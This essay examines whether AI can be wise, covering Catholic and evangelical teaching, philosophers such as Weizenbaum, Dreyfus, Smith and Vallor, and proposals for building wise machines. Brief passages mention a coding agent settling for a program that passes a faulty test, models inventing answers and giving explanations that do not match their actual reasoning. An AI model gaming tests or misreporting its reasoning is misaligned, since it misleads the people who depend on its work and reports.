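# Can AI Be Wise, or Is Wisdom Only Human?

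## What wisdom means, and why the Vatican says machines cannot have it

Some psychologists, computer scientists and artificial intelligence (AI) developers are trying to design machines that have wisdom or perform its functions. Some researchers call this artificial wisdom. The Catholic Church holds that they cannot succeed. Pope Leo XIV, like Francis before him, teaches that AI processes data, often faster and better than people do, but that wisdom is a different kind of thing, which only persons can have. The two sides disagree partly about machines and partly about what "wisdom" means.

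### Definitions of wisdom

Philosophers still start from Aristotle, who described practical wisdom (*phronesis*) in the sixth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, from the fourth century BC, as the virtue of judging and doing what is good in particular situations. He distinguished it from cleverness, which is skill at reaching any goal, good or bad. A swindler can be clever but not practically wise, because practical wisdom requires aiming at good ends. He observed that young people can excel at geometry and still lack practical wisdom, because it deals with particulars, which take years of experience to learn. He also thought that someone who sees what they ought to do but fails to do it lacks practical wisdom.

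Psychologists wanted to measure wisdom. From the 1980s, Paul Baltes and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin defined it as expertise in the difficult matters of planning, managing and making sense of life. In a typical study, they gave a volunteer a short problem, such as a fifteen-year-old girl who wants to get married right away, and asked the volunteer to think aloud. Trained raters then scored the transcript on five criteria: factual knowledge about life, knowledge of ways to handle its problems, attention to the person's circumstances and stage of life, tolerance of differing values, and a sense of how much remains uncertain. A volunteer who only says that fifteen is too young scores lower than one who asks which culture the girl lives in or whether she is dying.

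Robert Sternberg, an American psychologist, defined wisdom partly by its goal. In his 1998 balance theory, a wise person uses practical know-how, guided by values, to reach a common good by balancing their own interests against those of other people and of larger bodies such as a town or a country, over the short and long term. Newer accounts, such as that of the psychologists Samuel Johnson and Igor Grossmann, put more weight on how people monitor and steer their own thinking.

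The choice of definition matters a good deal. Baltes's raters score transcripts, so they could score a machine's in the same way. A transcript is not enough to judge practical wisdom in Aristotle's sense, which also depends on what a person wants and goes on to do.

### Advice, reasoning and agency

Suppose a woman's eighty-four-year-old father has begun to leave the stove on but wants to stay in his own house. Her brother wants him in a care home. She describes this to a chatbot that runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on text to predict what comes next and then trained further to answer and act.

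She may get wise advice, and whether she does depends only on the reply. If a geriatric nurse, or a friend who has been through the same thing, reads the reply and calls it wise, it is wise advice, however the system produced it.

Whether the system reasoned wisely depends on how it arrived at its reply. Wise reasoning shows humility, weighs several viewpoints and fits the situation. Here the chatbot would have to recognize what it cannot know from one message (how bad the forgetting is, what the father is afraid of), give fair weight to the brother's worry, and work out advice for this family rather than for families in general. The reply could be good even if the process was poor, for instance if the system had more or less reproduced an advice column that happened to fit.

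A wise agent is something more, a being that reliably sees what is good in a situation, cares about it and acts on it. The chatbot can be a wise agent only if it is a being that cares about the father.

### The Catholic argument

The Vatican's case is mainly about who can be wise. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Wisdom of the Heart*, his message for the Church's World Day of Social Communications, Francis (2024) described wisdom of the heart as the virtue that joins the whole to its parts and decisions to their consequences. He explained that in the Bible the heart is the place not only of feeling but also of freedom, decision and encounter with God. He called this wisdom a gift of the Holy Spirit and wrote that it "cannot be sought from machines". He granted that machines store and correlate data far beyond human capacity, but held that only human beings can make sense of it.

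The message is short and asserts more than it argues. It also conflates two things that Catholic theology usually separates. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas treated prudence (his term for Aristotle's practical wisdom) as a virtue that people can acquire through practice, and wisdom as a gift of the Spirit. A non-believer can argue about whether a machine could have the virtue, but there is little to argue about with the gift, since God gives it to whom he chooses.

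The Holy See gave fuller reasons a year later in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025 with Francis's approval. It begins with the meaning of "intelligence". AI researchers have long called a machine intelligent if it behaves in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. The Vatican departments, by contrast, take human intelligence to be a faculty of the whole person, bound up with willing, loving and choosing. They conclude that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but cannot think, and a footnote allows the word "thinking" for machines only in the sense of calculation.

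Paragraph 14 uses Aquinas's distinction between two modes of human intelligence. Reason (*ratio*) is the step-by-step analysis that leads to a judgment. Intellect (*intellectus*) is the direct grasp of a truth, and argument depends on it because an argument has to start from something one already sees. The woman with the ageing father sees that his attachment to his house matters before she reasons about how much. On this view, a machine might go through every step of an argument about him without ever seeing why any of it mattered.

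Paragraphs 31 to 33 say that people grow into their understanding through a body, emotions, other people and a personal history. The Holy See mentions what one can learn from an illness, an embrace of reconciliation or a sunset. AI systems train on large datasets that include records of human experience, but they have no such history of their own. Secular philosophers also argue from embodiment, but the Catholic argument adds the premise that body and soul form one nature, so a person's understanding is both bodily and spiritual.

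The last step of the argument, in paragraph 39, concerns moral agency. The Vatican holds that only a human being is a moral agent, who decides freely and accepts the consequences. Only a human being can hear the voice of conscience, discern "with prudence" and seek whatever good a situation allows. Prudence here is the Latin name for Aristotle's practical wisdom, so the Vatican is denying practical wisdom to machines outright. This argument supports Francis's statement, which the Holy See repeats in paragraph 114, that wisdom of the heart cannot be sought from machines.

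Leo XIV took up the theme soon after his election in May 2025. His *Message of the Holy Father to participants in the Second Annual Conference* (Leo XIV, 2025), written for a Rome meeting on AI and corporate governance, warned against confusing access to data with intelligence. "Authentic wisdom", he added, has more to do with recognizing the true meaning of life than with having data available. This is a limited objection to artificial wisdom, because anyone who builds on the Berlin model or Sternberg's theory already agrees that data is not enough. Factual knowledge is one of the Berlin model's five criteria, and Sternberg's theory centers on values and balance. But Leo was mostly worried about the young, who can look up more than any generation before them and who, he wrote, still need an apprenticeship with their elders.

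Leo XIV's fullest statement is *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), an encyclical, which is a pope's formal teaching letter. In paragraph 99, he writes that AI systems have no body, experiences or conscience, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not mature through living with others. He says they do not know "from within" what it is to love someone, have a friend, work or be responsible. They can imitate analysis and simulate empathy, he writes, but "they do not understand what they produce", because they lack the emotional, relational and spiritual perspective through which people grow in wisdom. He describes what engineers call learning as statistical adaptation without inner growth.

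Paragraphs 118 to 120 of the encyclical contain a better argument than the contrast with data. There Leo XIV describes wisdom as something people come to through their limits, such as rejection, the illness or death of someone they love, and their own failures. He does not explicitly apply this to machines, but it is easy to do so. If wisdom grows out of losses that one has actually suffered, then a system that has nothing to lose cannot acquire it, whatever text it trains on. But suffering is clearly not sufficient for wisdom, since plenty of people suffer without becoming wise. The encyclical also draws only on human lives, and gives no argument that suffering is necessary for every being that might be wise.

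In October 2026 the Pope presented the list from paragraph 99 to AI scientists in person. The Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, organised the meeting. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* names the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark among the participants. Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, told them that machines are tools and not persons. He also opposed giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, since this could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm facing "a faceless entity". Unlike the earlier reasons, this one does not depend on belief in a soul, because anyone can worry that a company might blame its software to avoid responsibility.

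### What evidence could and could not touch

The Vatican's wording does not always separate the claims that can be tested from those that cannot. In paragraph 32, the Holy See wrote that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment. Taken alone, that describes the technology of January 2025, and better systems could make it out of date. But a footnote to paragraph 10 rules out such a revision for intelligence as a whole. Even if a future artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any intellectual task that a person can, appeared truly intelligent, it "would still remain functional in nature".

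No test result could refute this claim. A higher score would only show that the machine performs more functions, and the footnote already accepts that machines can perform them. Being immune to test results is not in itself a fault. A perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery, because a banknote's origin makes it genuine, and examining the paper can't change that. But accepting the claim depends on accepting a view of the human person that the Church holds partly on philosophical grounds and partly on faith.

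According to Vatican City State's *Prioritizing Human and Social Values in the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a message in Leo's name to a United Nations summit that July denied that AI can make moral judgments or form authentic relationships, as paragraph 32 does, but left out the paragraph's qualifier "currently".

The premise that AI is "lacking a physical body" is ambiguous. The Holy See means a living body that forms one nature with a spirit, as the earlier paragraphs on body and soul explain. A robotics engineer might instead take the phrase as a specification to meet, since cameras, touch sensors and years of moving about a house would give a machine something like a bodily history. That machine would still lack a body in the Vatican's sense. This premise therefore depends on the theology too, although it looks more like an observation about today's computers than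 the other premises do.

A harder problem is how Leo XIV can know that AI systems do not understand what they produce, as he states flatly in paragraph 99 of the encyclical. In paragraph 98 he accepts that developers "cultivate" current systems more than they build them, and that the systems' internal representations and computational processes remain unknown, even to the people who make them. He also warns that any statement about AI may soon be out of date.

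Leo XIV's stated reason is that AI lacks the perspective of a being that feels, relates to others and has a spiritual life. He does not claim to have learned this by examining AI's internals, and he could not have. If understanding requires such a perspective, paragraphs 98 and 99 are consistent, and ignorance about the internals does not matter. Someone who thinks that understanding consists in how a system organises and uses information will say that paragraph 99 settles too early a question that paragraph 98 leaves open. Because the disagreement is over what understanding is, examining the internals would settle the matter only for someone who holds this second view. In *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2026) more or less acknowledged where his confidence comes from when he said that the Church has no technical answers but brings "a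 wisdom concerning the human".

### A Catholic reply and two criticisms

I think the best short defence to give a sceptic is a deliberately one-sided one by Thomas Banchoff, who directs Georgetown University's Berkley Center for Religion, Peace, and World Affairs.

In a 2025 article in the Catholic magazine Commonweal, he argued that two beliefs are articles of faith: that human intelligence arises solely from the physical workings of the brain, and that enough computation might one day become conscious. He was not trying to prove the Church's view, only to show that its opponents are in no stronger position. By this reasoning, an engineer who objects that no test could refute the Vatican's view would also need to name a test that could refute materialism.

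That puts the two sides on an equal footing, but it does not favor the Church. Banchoff also concedes, as the Vatican does not, that the gulf between human and machine intelligence might close if science someday reduced consciousness and free will to material causes and machines could replicate them. He doubts that this will happen, but his version of the claim, unlike the footnote's, could turn out to be false.

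The Vatican also has a moral reason for its stance. In paragraph 34 it warns that equating human and artificial intelligence too closely encourages people to value one another by the work they can do. By that measure, the father in the example would lose his worth as he loses his memory. Many people who do not share the theology will share this worry. Yet the Vatican also insists in the same paragraph that dignity has never depended on abilities. If so, acknowledging that a machine has some ability, even wise reasoning, does not lessen the father's dignity.

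The Vatican holds that AI can simulate empathy but cannot replicate it. Banchoff wrote in Commonweal that this "seems true now", but he found it far from certain to remain true. He also thought the note paid too little attention to how convincing the simulation would become. That matters because the woman may come to treat the chatbot as a wise friend whether or not it is one.

The other criticism comes from Filipović, a social ethicist at the University of Vienna, whose essay *Antiqua et nova* takes its title from the Vatican note. He objected that people always approach the true and the good with tools, such as writing and libraries. If human beings are as relational as the Vatican maintains, he reasoned, their relations with machines may also help them understand the truth. This challenges Francis's phrase about wisdom that "cannot be sought from machines", because even if the machine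 isn't wise, a person might well become wiser with its help, as people do with the help of books.

Leo XIV seems to leave room for machines to give good advice. In paragraph 100 of the encyclical, he grants that artificial words of advice can be "at times genuinely helpful", while warning that they can create the illusion of a relationship. In January 2026, according to USCCB's *Let communication be conducted by real human beings, not AI, pope says*, he criticised naive reliance on AI as an "oracle" of all advice. Both remarks are about how people use the advice, and in neither does he say that the advice must be bad. The Vatican's position on wise reasoning is less clear. It concedes that machines can imitate analytical skill but denies that they understand, so the answer depends on whether wise reasoning requires understanding or only the right steps.

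### Evangelical Protestant statements

American evangelicals had made a similar denial several years earlier, with a shorter argument. In April 2019 the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission, the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, released *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*, a set of twelve articles of affirmations and denials. The signatories affirm that God made human beings in his image, with moral agency, and deny that anyone should assign such agency to technology. They also deny that people can or should hand over their moral accountability to any form of AI "that will ever be created".

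For the Vatican, a moral agent is someone who chooses freely and answers to conscience. The evangelical signatories add that God will judge only human beings, both for their own actions and for the tools they make. On this view, if the daughter follows bad advice and her father comes to harm, she and the chatbot's makers may have to answer for it, but the chatbot will not. This is a clear rule about responsibility, but it doesn't explain what practical wisdom is or how anyone acquires it, so it is less of an answer to a psychologist who thinks a machine could reason wisely without being responsible for anything.

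The signatories are more welcoming of advice from AI than Francis was. They explicitly endorse using AI to inform and aid human reasoning, including in moral decisions, as long as a human makes the decision.

Later evangelical texts have dealt more with policy than with the nature of wisdom. In June 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention adopted a resolution on AI and emerging technologies that asked for human dignity to be central to any rules on their use. Such resolutions express the view of the delegates at one annual meeting and do not bind local churches, whereas an encyclical carries the pope's teaching authority. In May 2025 two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote an open letter to President Trump that supported powerful AI tools for curing disease and solving practical problems, and opposed autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody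 knows how to control. They evidently thought such machines might be built. Under the 2019 principles, a machine could be smarter than people and still not be a moral agent.

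## Philosophical arguments about judgment and practical wisdom in machines

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was one of the earliest secular critics of machine wisdom. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a chatbot whose best-known script parodied a psychotherapist. It picked out keywords in what a person typed and turned the sentence into a reply, usually a question. In *The Limits of Computation*, Berry (2023) quotes Weizenbaum as saying he was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with the program.

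### Weizenbaum on tasks that demand wisdom

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that some of these may even be correct (reprinted in Berry, *Judging Computation*, 2024). He objected that computers would reach them "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Since nobody had a way of making computers wise, he concluded, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom".

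John McCarthy, who led AI research at Stanford, misread Weizenbaum's book as claiming that computers cannot reason as well as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) replied that he saw no way to set a limit on the intelligence a computer could in principle reach. According to Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025), he was even willing to consider an advanced robot "a kind of animal".

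The key passage combines a temporary argument with a permanent one. The temporary argument is that sentencing a defendant takes wisdom, nobody knows how to build a wise computer, and so nobody should let a computer pass sentence. It would lapse on the day someone built a wise computer. The permanent argument draws on the rest of the book:

1. An intelligence learns about human affairs through its experience of the world, which Weizenbaum called its socialization.
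2. A computer's socialization must differ from a human being's.
3. So a computer's intelligence will always be alien to some human affairs, however great it becomes.
4. People ought not to let an alien intelligence settle those affairs, even when its answers are correct.

Only the last step of Weizenbaum's argument says what computers ought not to do. The other steps concern what a computer cannot understand, and the last doesn't follow from them without a further reason. Weizenbaum's reason was that treating someone as less than a whole person dehumanizes them. McCarthy saw nothing wrong with a machine therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomies also "cured" certain disorders, and that therapy by computer would lead patients to see themselves as mere objects. The comparison is weak because a lobotomy destroys brain tissue, whereas the harm to a patient's self-image is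 a prediction, which Weizenbaum offered as a belief and researchers could check by following patients.

Weizenbaum's claim about socialization also needs more support than he gave it. A computer's experience will differ from a person's, but people's experiences differ too, and a priest who has never married can give a couple good advice. Weizenbaum has to show that the difference is too large for a computer to do the same. That was easier to believe of ELIZA than of a model trained on a great deal of what people have written about their families.

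Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that a program is less dangerous if it can show its line of reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions, and if the person in charge is able and willing to override it. He added that it is sometimes right to treat people as anonymous, as in voting. Large language models only partly meet these conditions for reducing danger, because they will explain any answer on request, but the explanation may not match the process that produced the answer.

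Weizenbaum's examples were judges and psychiatrists, whose words settle cases or treat patients. He distinguished deciding, which a program can do, from choosing, which Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* describes as the product of judgment and open to emotion. On this view, the woman with the ageing father would be wrong to let a chatbot choose where he lives, but she can ask it for advice and choose herself. The danger is that in practice she stops making the choice. As Berry notes, Weizenbaum warned in 1972 that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says".

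### Dreyfus on skill and rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, argued that computers cannot do what human experts do. He and his brother Stuart, an engineer, described how people acquire a skill. A novice driver follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed, while an expert responds to the whole situation without consulting rules. *Intuitive interaction flow* (2024), which summarises their model, adds that returning to the rules can disrupt an expert's grasp of a complex situation. Hubert Dreyfus later described Aristotle's practically wise person as this kind of expert, someone who sees what to do without deducing it.

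In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and Dreyfus argued that everyday understanding may well be know-how, a grasp of what to do in a vast number of special cases. A child learns how liquids and solids behave by playing with them for years, and probably never forms a theory of them. Most AI programs until then had applied written rules to stored facts, so they could not have this know-how if it does not consist of rules.

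Nobody writes such rules for a large language model, which learns from examples. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) agrees with Dreyfus that rules can't capture skill, but concludes that machines that learn can get past this obstacle. Its example is Cook Ding, a butcher in an ancient Chinese story who carves an ox with effortless skill. No list of if-then rules could capture the angles of his wrist, but roboticists have made their real advances in dexterity through imitation and trial and error. Some of Dreyfus's evidence is also out of date. In *The Role of the Body in Intelligent Behavior*, a chapter of his 1972 book, he observed that computers dealt brilliantly with abstract logic but not with pattern recognition or language, both of which they now handle.

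The 1988 article contains a better argument, which applies to machines that learn. Any set of examples can be generalized in many ways, so a network needs some sense of which way is appropriate. The designer can build in limits, but then the network shows the designer's intelligence, and only in one context. Dreyfus and Dreyfus concluded that to learn from its own experience as people do, a network must share human needs, desires and emotions, and have a humanlike body with "vulnerability to injury".

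The claim that a machine needs a body to judge what is appropriate has held up badly as a prediction about behaviour. Language models have no bodies, yet they generalize from examples in ways that people find appropriate across a huge range of contexts. They seem to have acquired the human sense of appropriateness from text that people wrote and from people's ratings of their answers. *Summarizing 20th century discussions* reproduces a passage in which Hubert Dreyfus raised a similar objection to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. He pointed out that a game supplies an obvious rule for giving rewards but human life does not, and that people need no such rule because they have needs and emotions. Engineers have since got around this by training a second model to predict which of two answers people will prefer and using its scores as the reward.

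Even so, the preferences belong to the people who gave the ratings, and this is the part of Dreyfus's position that still holds. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, grants that the engineering worked but maintains that models can handle uncertainty and not ambiguity. A model can be 60% confident in one interpretation and 40% in another, but according to Shakeri it cannot recognize that some situations call for commitment instead of probability, because it has no stake in them. The claim about recognition seems too strong, since a chatbot can tell the woman that no calculation will settle where her father should live. The claim about stakes is more plausible, though Shakeri presents his whole account as an interpretation and does not try to prove that a machine could never have a stake in anything.

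### Smith on reckoning and judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, did not rest his case on rules at all. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) he used "reckoning" for calculation of every sort, including what neural networks do, and kept "judgment" for thought that answers to the world. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A thinker that exercises judgment distinguishes its picture of the world from the world itself, and gives way when the two conflict.
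2. Doing this requires commitment. The thinker must care whether it has things right and take responsibility for what it does.
3. Present AI systems process representations extremely well, but have no such commitment.
4. So they reckon and do not judge.

Smith thought that current methods were not leading to machines that could judge, and that people would do harm by giving reckoning systems work that needs judgment. He did not claim that no machine could ever judge.

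An engineer might answer that many systems already revise their work when it conflicts with the world. A coding agent runs its program, sees a test fail and rewrites the program. Smith could reply that the agent does so because training rewarded it for passing tests, so it has no reason of its own to keep working on a bad program that passes a faulty test. That is true of some agents, but a careless human programmer would also stop there, and a more careful agent might continue. If no amount of care in an agent's behaviour could count as commitment, the difference between reckoning and judgment would be as untestable as the Vatican's claim that machine intelligence is only functional.

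Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, accepts that consequence. In his account, to undertake a commitment is to hold a position in a practice where others can challenge you, sanction you and withdraw your standing. Language models hold no such position, however capable they become, so no benchmark could show that they do. He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position. His account explains well why a chatbot is not accountable for its advice, but it shows less about wisdom, since a hermit who answers to nobody might still be wise.

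In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) list seven differences between how people and language models reach a judgment, including experience, motivation and values. At each step a model samples the next piece of text from a probability distribution over possible continuations, and nothing in that procedure separates true continuations from false ones. They infer that the model tracks patterns in language and has no beliefs about the world.

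The inference is hasty because a description of the sampling does not explain how the model works out the probabilities. To predict what a sensible aunt would write to a quarrelling family, a model may need to represent much about families. Some of the seven differences are also matters of degree, and better systems can reduce them. For example, Quattrociocchi and his co-authors cite trouble with sarcasm but acknowledge that recent models have improved. Greater accuracy would not remove the difference in motivation, which is closer to what Smith had in mind.

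### Vallor on the mirror

In *The AI Mirror* (2024), Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, compares AI systems to mirrors. She argues that a model trained on the record of what people have said and done reflects their thinking without doing any of its own, just as a mirror reflects a face without having one. It also enlarges some parts of the record and leaves others out. In her view, a model that reflects other people's virtue does not thereby have virtue, because a person forms virtue through practice, by acting, getting things wrong and trying again among other people. She adds that the record shows the past, whereas people need practical wisdom most when the past is a poor guide.

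The metaphor fits the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, better than the later stages. In those, developers repeatedly reward some answers over others, which changes how the model tends to respond. This looks more like practice than reflection. Learning from a record also doesn't prevent originality, since people learn their values largely from others and then revise them.

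The strength of this reply depends on what counts as practice. *Virtue and artificial moral intelligence* describes virtue as a process of development in which an agent becomes more sensitive and self-controlled, so judging one action requires looking at the agent's larger life. Most chatbots undergo little of this development. They may keep notes on a conversation, but giving someone bad advice does not normally change the underlying model.

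### Smith's and Vallor's accounts of one quarrel

Suppose the woman and her brother have stopped speaking, and she asks a chatbot what to write to him. It suggests that she admit the stove is dangerous, ask what else he has seen, and propose a month with a daily carer before anyone decides. A geriatric nurse reads the advice and thinks it wise.

The chatbot had only her account, and her brother may have found their father outside in his slippers one night and told nobody. Someone with judgment would also suggest asking the brother, but for Smith the suggestion counts as judgment only if the adviser is trying to understand the father himself and recognizes that her message may misrepresent him. A family friend who gave the same advice would want to know how the month went and would feel bad if the father got hurt, whereas the chatbot has no such concern unless someone can show that it does.

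On Vallor's account, we should examine where the advice comes from. Adult children probably write far more about ageing parents than parents with failing memories write about their children, so a model may reflect the children's worries better than the father's. It may also reflect a culture that sees living alone as dignified, while this family would find it natural for him to move in with his son. Better training data could correct some of this, but it would not address Vallor's other worry, that a brother and sister who leave every difficult message to a chatbot get less practice at settling quarrels themselves.

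Smith denies that the chatbot judged, and Vallor denies that it has the virtue displayed in its draft, but both can agree with the nurse that the advice is wise.

### The debate over artificial phronesis

Philosophers and engineers in machine ethics, a field that tries to design machines that behave ethically, have argued especially about Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom. In 2022, Mihaela Constantinescu and Roger Crisp distinguished doing what a virtuous person would do from doing it virtuously. A man, a rolling stone and a robot might each push a child out of the path of a car. The robot's act may resemble the man's more than the stone's, but Aristotle's virtuous person acts with knowledge, chooses the act for its own sake and does so from a firm character. Constantinescu and Crisp held that a robot lacks both such a character and the personal history that lets someone see what a particular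 situation requires.

Their argument has a gap. They allowed that AI might soon act with knowledge and choose actions for their own sake, but denied that it could act for the right reasons, partly because it decides by calculation. If it really chose to save the child for the child's sake, it is hard to see which right reason it lacks. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* follows them and identifies the missing element as conscious experience, through which virtuous people perceive their reasons. This answers the objection only if machines have no conscious experience and virtue requires it, and defenders of virtuous machines dispute at least the second point.

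Jakob Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, is one of these defenders. He takes a functional view, on which having a virtue means having a disposition that works in the right way, whatever the agent is made of. In 2022 he built simulated agents with adjustable dispositions and placed them in a tragedy of the commons, where each agent gains by taking more but all of them lose if everyone does. The agents learned to cooperate through experience, guided by a reward that stood for *eudaimonia*, Aristotle's word for a flourishing life. This shows that engineers can implement parts of Aristotle's theory, but not that the agents flourished, because Stenseke decided in advance what would count as flourishing, and working that out is a large part of what practical wisdom is for. Constantinescu and Crisp made a similar criticism of an earlier proposal, comparing its rewards to those used to train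 a dog.

Okamoto (2023), in *Clockwork Courage*, also defends virtuous robots, arguing that robots will do work that affects people's well-being and so need an internal way to regulate their behaviour. That is a good reason to want reliable dispositions in a robot, whether or not they amount to virtue. Ohlhorst, in *Virtues for AI*, avoids part of the dispute by proposing "artificial virtues" (Stenseke's term), which are excellent dispositions suited to the ways AI systems differ from people in structure and capacities. According to *A for Artificial, but Also Alien*, a much stronger AI would probably have virtues that seem strange to us, because its body, needs and sense of time would differ from ours. This may not reassure someone who wants an AI's advice about an ageing father.

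John Sullins, a philosopher at Sonoma State University, defines artificial phronesis as a functional equivalent of practical wisdom that would let a designed system deal ethically with people in new situations that call for a creative solution. A machine would need it to count as a moral agent on a par with humans. Sullins takes no position on whether anyone will achieve it. He expects that for a long time machines will only simulate ethical judgment, and he warns that people could mistake the simulation for the real thing. His definition doesn't require a machine to be conscious, but it sets a higher standard than Stenseke's simulation met.

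### Do the conditions exclude every machine?

Groff and Symons (2023) set present technology aside and ask whether a machine could in principle make wise judgements in Aristotle's sense. The critics argue that wisdom requires a body, something at stake, formation through practice, and responsibility, all of which today's chatbots appear to lack.

Requiring a body excludes chatbots but not robots. Dreyfus and Dreyfus required a humanlike body that moves as ours do and can be injured, and engineers can try to build one. According to *Transforming Agency* (2024), language models that control physical robots bring AI much closer to the embodied view of mind that sceptics favoured, though it was then too early to judge the results. If Dreyfus is right, an adviser on human affairs needs a body like ours but does not need to be human or even alive.

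It is harder to build a machine that has something at stake. A robot can run out of charge, but it is unclear whether that is bad for the robot in the way that hunger is bad for an animal. Some philosophers hold that things can matter only to an organism that has to keep itself alive. If so, wisdom requires being alive but not being human, and an artificial organism might qualify. Having something at stake would still not be enough, since a dog has plenty at stake but no practical wisdom. Smith requires commitment, which he does not restrict to living things.

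If wisdom must be formed through practice, systems that stop learning before they meet the people they advise cannot be wise. It is much harder to exclude a machine that spent years with one family, saw the results of its advice and changed in response, and Vallor's argument gives no clear reason to do so. Weizenbaum's does, because he thought that a computer's socialization must always differ from a person's. His is the only one of these arguments that implies only humans can ever understand some human affairs, and it relies on the unproven claim that the difference will always be too large for a computer to understand them.

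Whether a machine can be responsible depends more on people than on the machine. In Fenoglio's sense, a machine could be responsible only if people set up institutions that held it to its commitments. He neither predicts nor rules out such institutions. Legal responsibility does not require being alive, since courts already hold companies liable. But a fine works on a company because its owners and managers mind losing money, and it is not obvious what a court could take that a chatbot would mind losing.

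## Proposals for building wise AI

The philosophers mostly asked what a machine would have to be to count as wise, while psychologists who want to build one tend to start from what wisdom does for people. *Imagining and building wise machines*, by Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, is one of the most detailed proposals. Its eleven authors include Samuel Johnson and Igor Grossmann, both at the University of Waterloo, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. It appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026, as an opinion article that proposes a design and reports no experiment.

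### Intractable problems

Johnson and his co-authors think wisdom is for intractable problems, which calculation cannot settle. A problem may be intractable because values conflict and have no common scale, or because the outcome could change what a person wants. It may be impossible to list the possible outcomes or estimate their probabilities. Conditions may keep changing, or the case may lie far outside anyone's experience. Sometimes a best answer exists, but finding it would take more computing power than anyone has.

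The question of where the woman's father should live is intractable in several of these ways. His safety and independence can't be measured on a common scale, a move might change what he wants, and his memory may keep getting worse.

People handle such problems partly with what Johnson and colleagues call object-level strategies, which produce a candidate answer. Many are rules of thumb, such as putting family relationships first or avoiding the worst case. People also tell themselves a causal story about how things would unfold, or use a formal tool such as a risk score. These strategies often conflict. For example, "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both sensible, but you can't learn from either proverb when to follow the other.

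A wise person therefore needs metacognition, the ability to monitor and steer their own thinking. They use it to find the information a strategy needs, choose between conflicting strategies, and check that the result is plausible before acting on it. The article focuses mainly on perspectival metacognition, the coordination of several, often incompatible, viewpoints on a problem. Checking a sum for mistakes is also metacognition, but it isn't perspectival, because a sum has a right answer. Perspectival metacognition includes knowing the limits of one's knowledge, noticing what makes a case unusual, asking for other views, and balancing people's interests.

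One of the article's examples is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist with a patient whose symptoms she does not understand. She recognizes that her usual strategies do not fit the case and seeks information from a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better. Two rules now conflict, since she should trust her own judgment but also trust knowledgeable experts. She considers whether the patient's situation is too unusual for her colleague's expertise to apply, decides that it is not, and adopts his view. The article does not describe a final check, but she would presumably check that his explanation fits the test results before treating the patient.

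A program could in principle carry out all of these steps. According to Johnson and his co-authors, current AI systems are weakest at managing their strategies. Language models have rudimentary metacognition. On easier mathematics problems, for example, they can tell whether a step went in the right direction. But they often invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance, and they misjudge their own abilities. The researchers expect better metacognition to make AI more reliable in unfamiliar situations, easier to understand, more cooperative and safer.

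### Strategies instead of fixed values

Alignment usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals and values its makers or users intend. Johnson and colleagues would rather give AI the right strategies. They argue that people disagree about values and that nobody has settled whose values an AI should have. They add that today's values may be wrong, as many past values were, and that building them into machines could hold back moral progress.

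Their example is a bias toward inaction. The AI would hold back from an action if it risked harm under any one of several conflicting human norms. It would use metacognition to regulate this rule, by finding out what the norms are and guarding against overconfidence. The authors also want institutions to share the work, as governments and markets do when people's interests conflict.

I don't think this avoids the disagreement about values. Somebody still has to decide which norms count, and an AI that deferred to all of them could do very little. Moving the father against his will harms him by his own standards, but doing nothing harms him by his son's, because it leaves him alone with the stove. The proposal does make agreement easier, since people with very different values can want an adviser that asks for the facts and hears the other side.

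### Training and scoring

Developers usually train a model by scoring its outputs, not the reasoning behind them. The article concedes that an output may please a human judge for the wrong reasons, and that a model trained this way would often "emulate the decisions of a wise human" without being wise. Vallor makes much the same criticism in describing AI as a mirror, but the article supports building wise AI.

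They suggest that developers first train a model to choose the right strategy, for instance by recognizing when a case calls for humility, and then train it to carry out that strategy. Alternatively, developers could ask the model for both its strategy and its answer, and reward it only if both are right. With the woman's message, the model would have to recognize that it has heard only one side of the quarrel, and then write a reply that helps her find out the other.

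However, a model's stated strategy is also an output, and Johnson and colleagues themselves cite research in which models gave explanations that did not match their underlying reasoning. A model could learn to name the right strategy and write a matching reply without using that strategy to produce it. It would then be emulating a wise person's explanations as well as their decisions. Johnson and colleagues point out that people may be no different. On one theory, which their co-author Nick Chater has defended, people also make up their reasons after the fact, and the reasons are useful because they constrain what people do next. If that is right, it is unfair to demand more of a machine, but it is also less clear what the training is supposed to instil.

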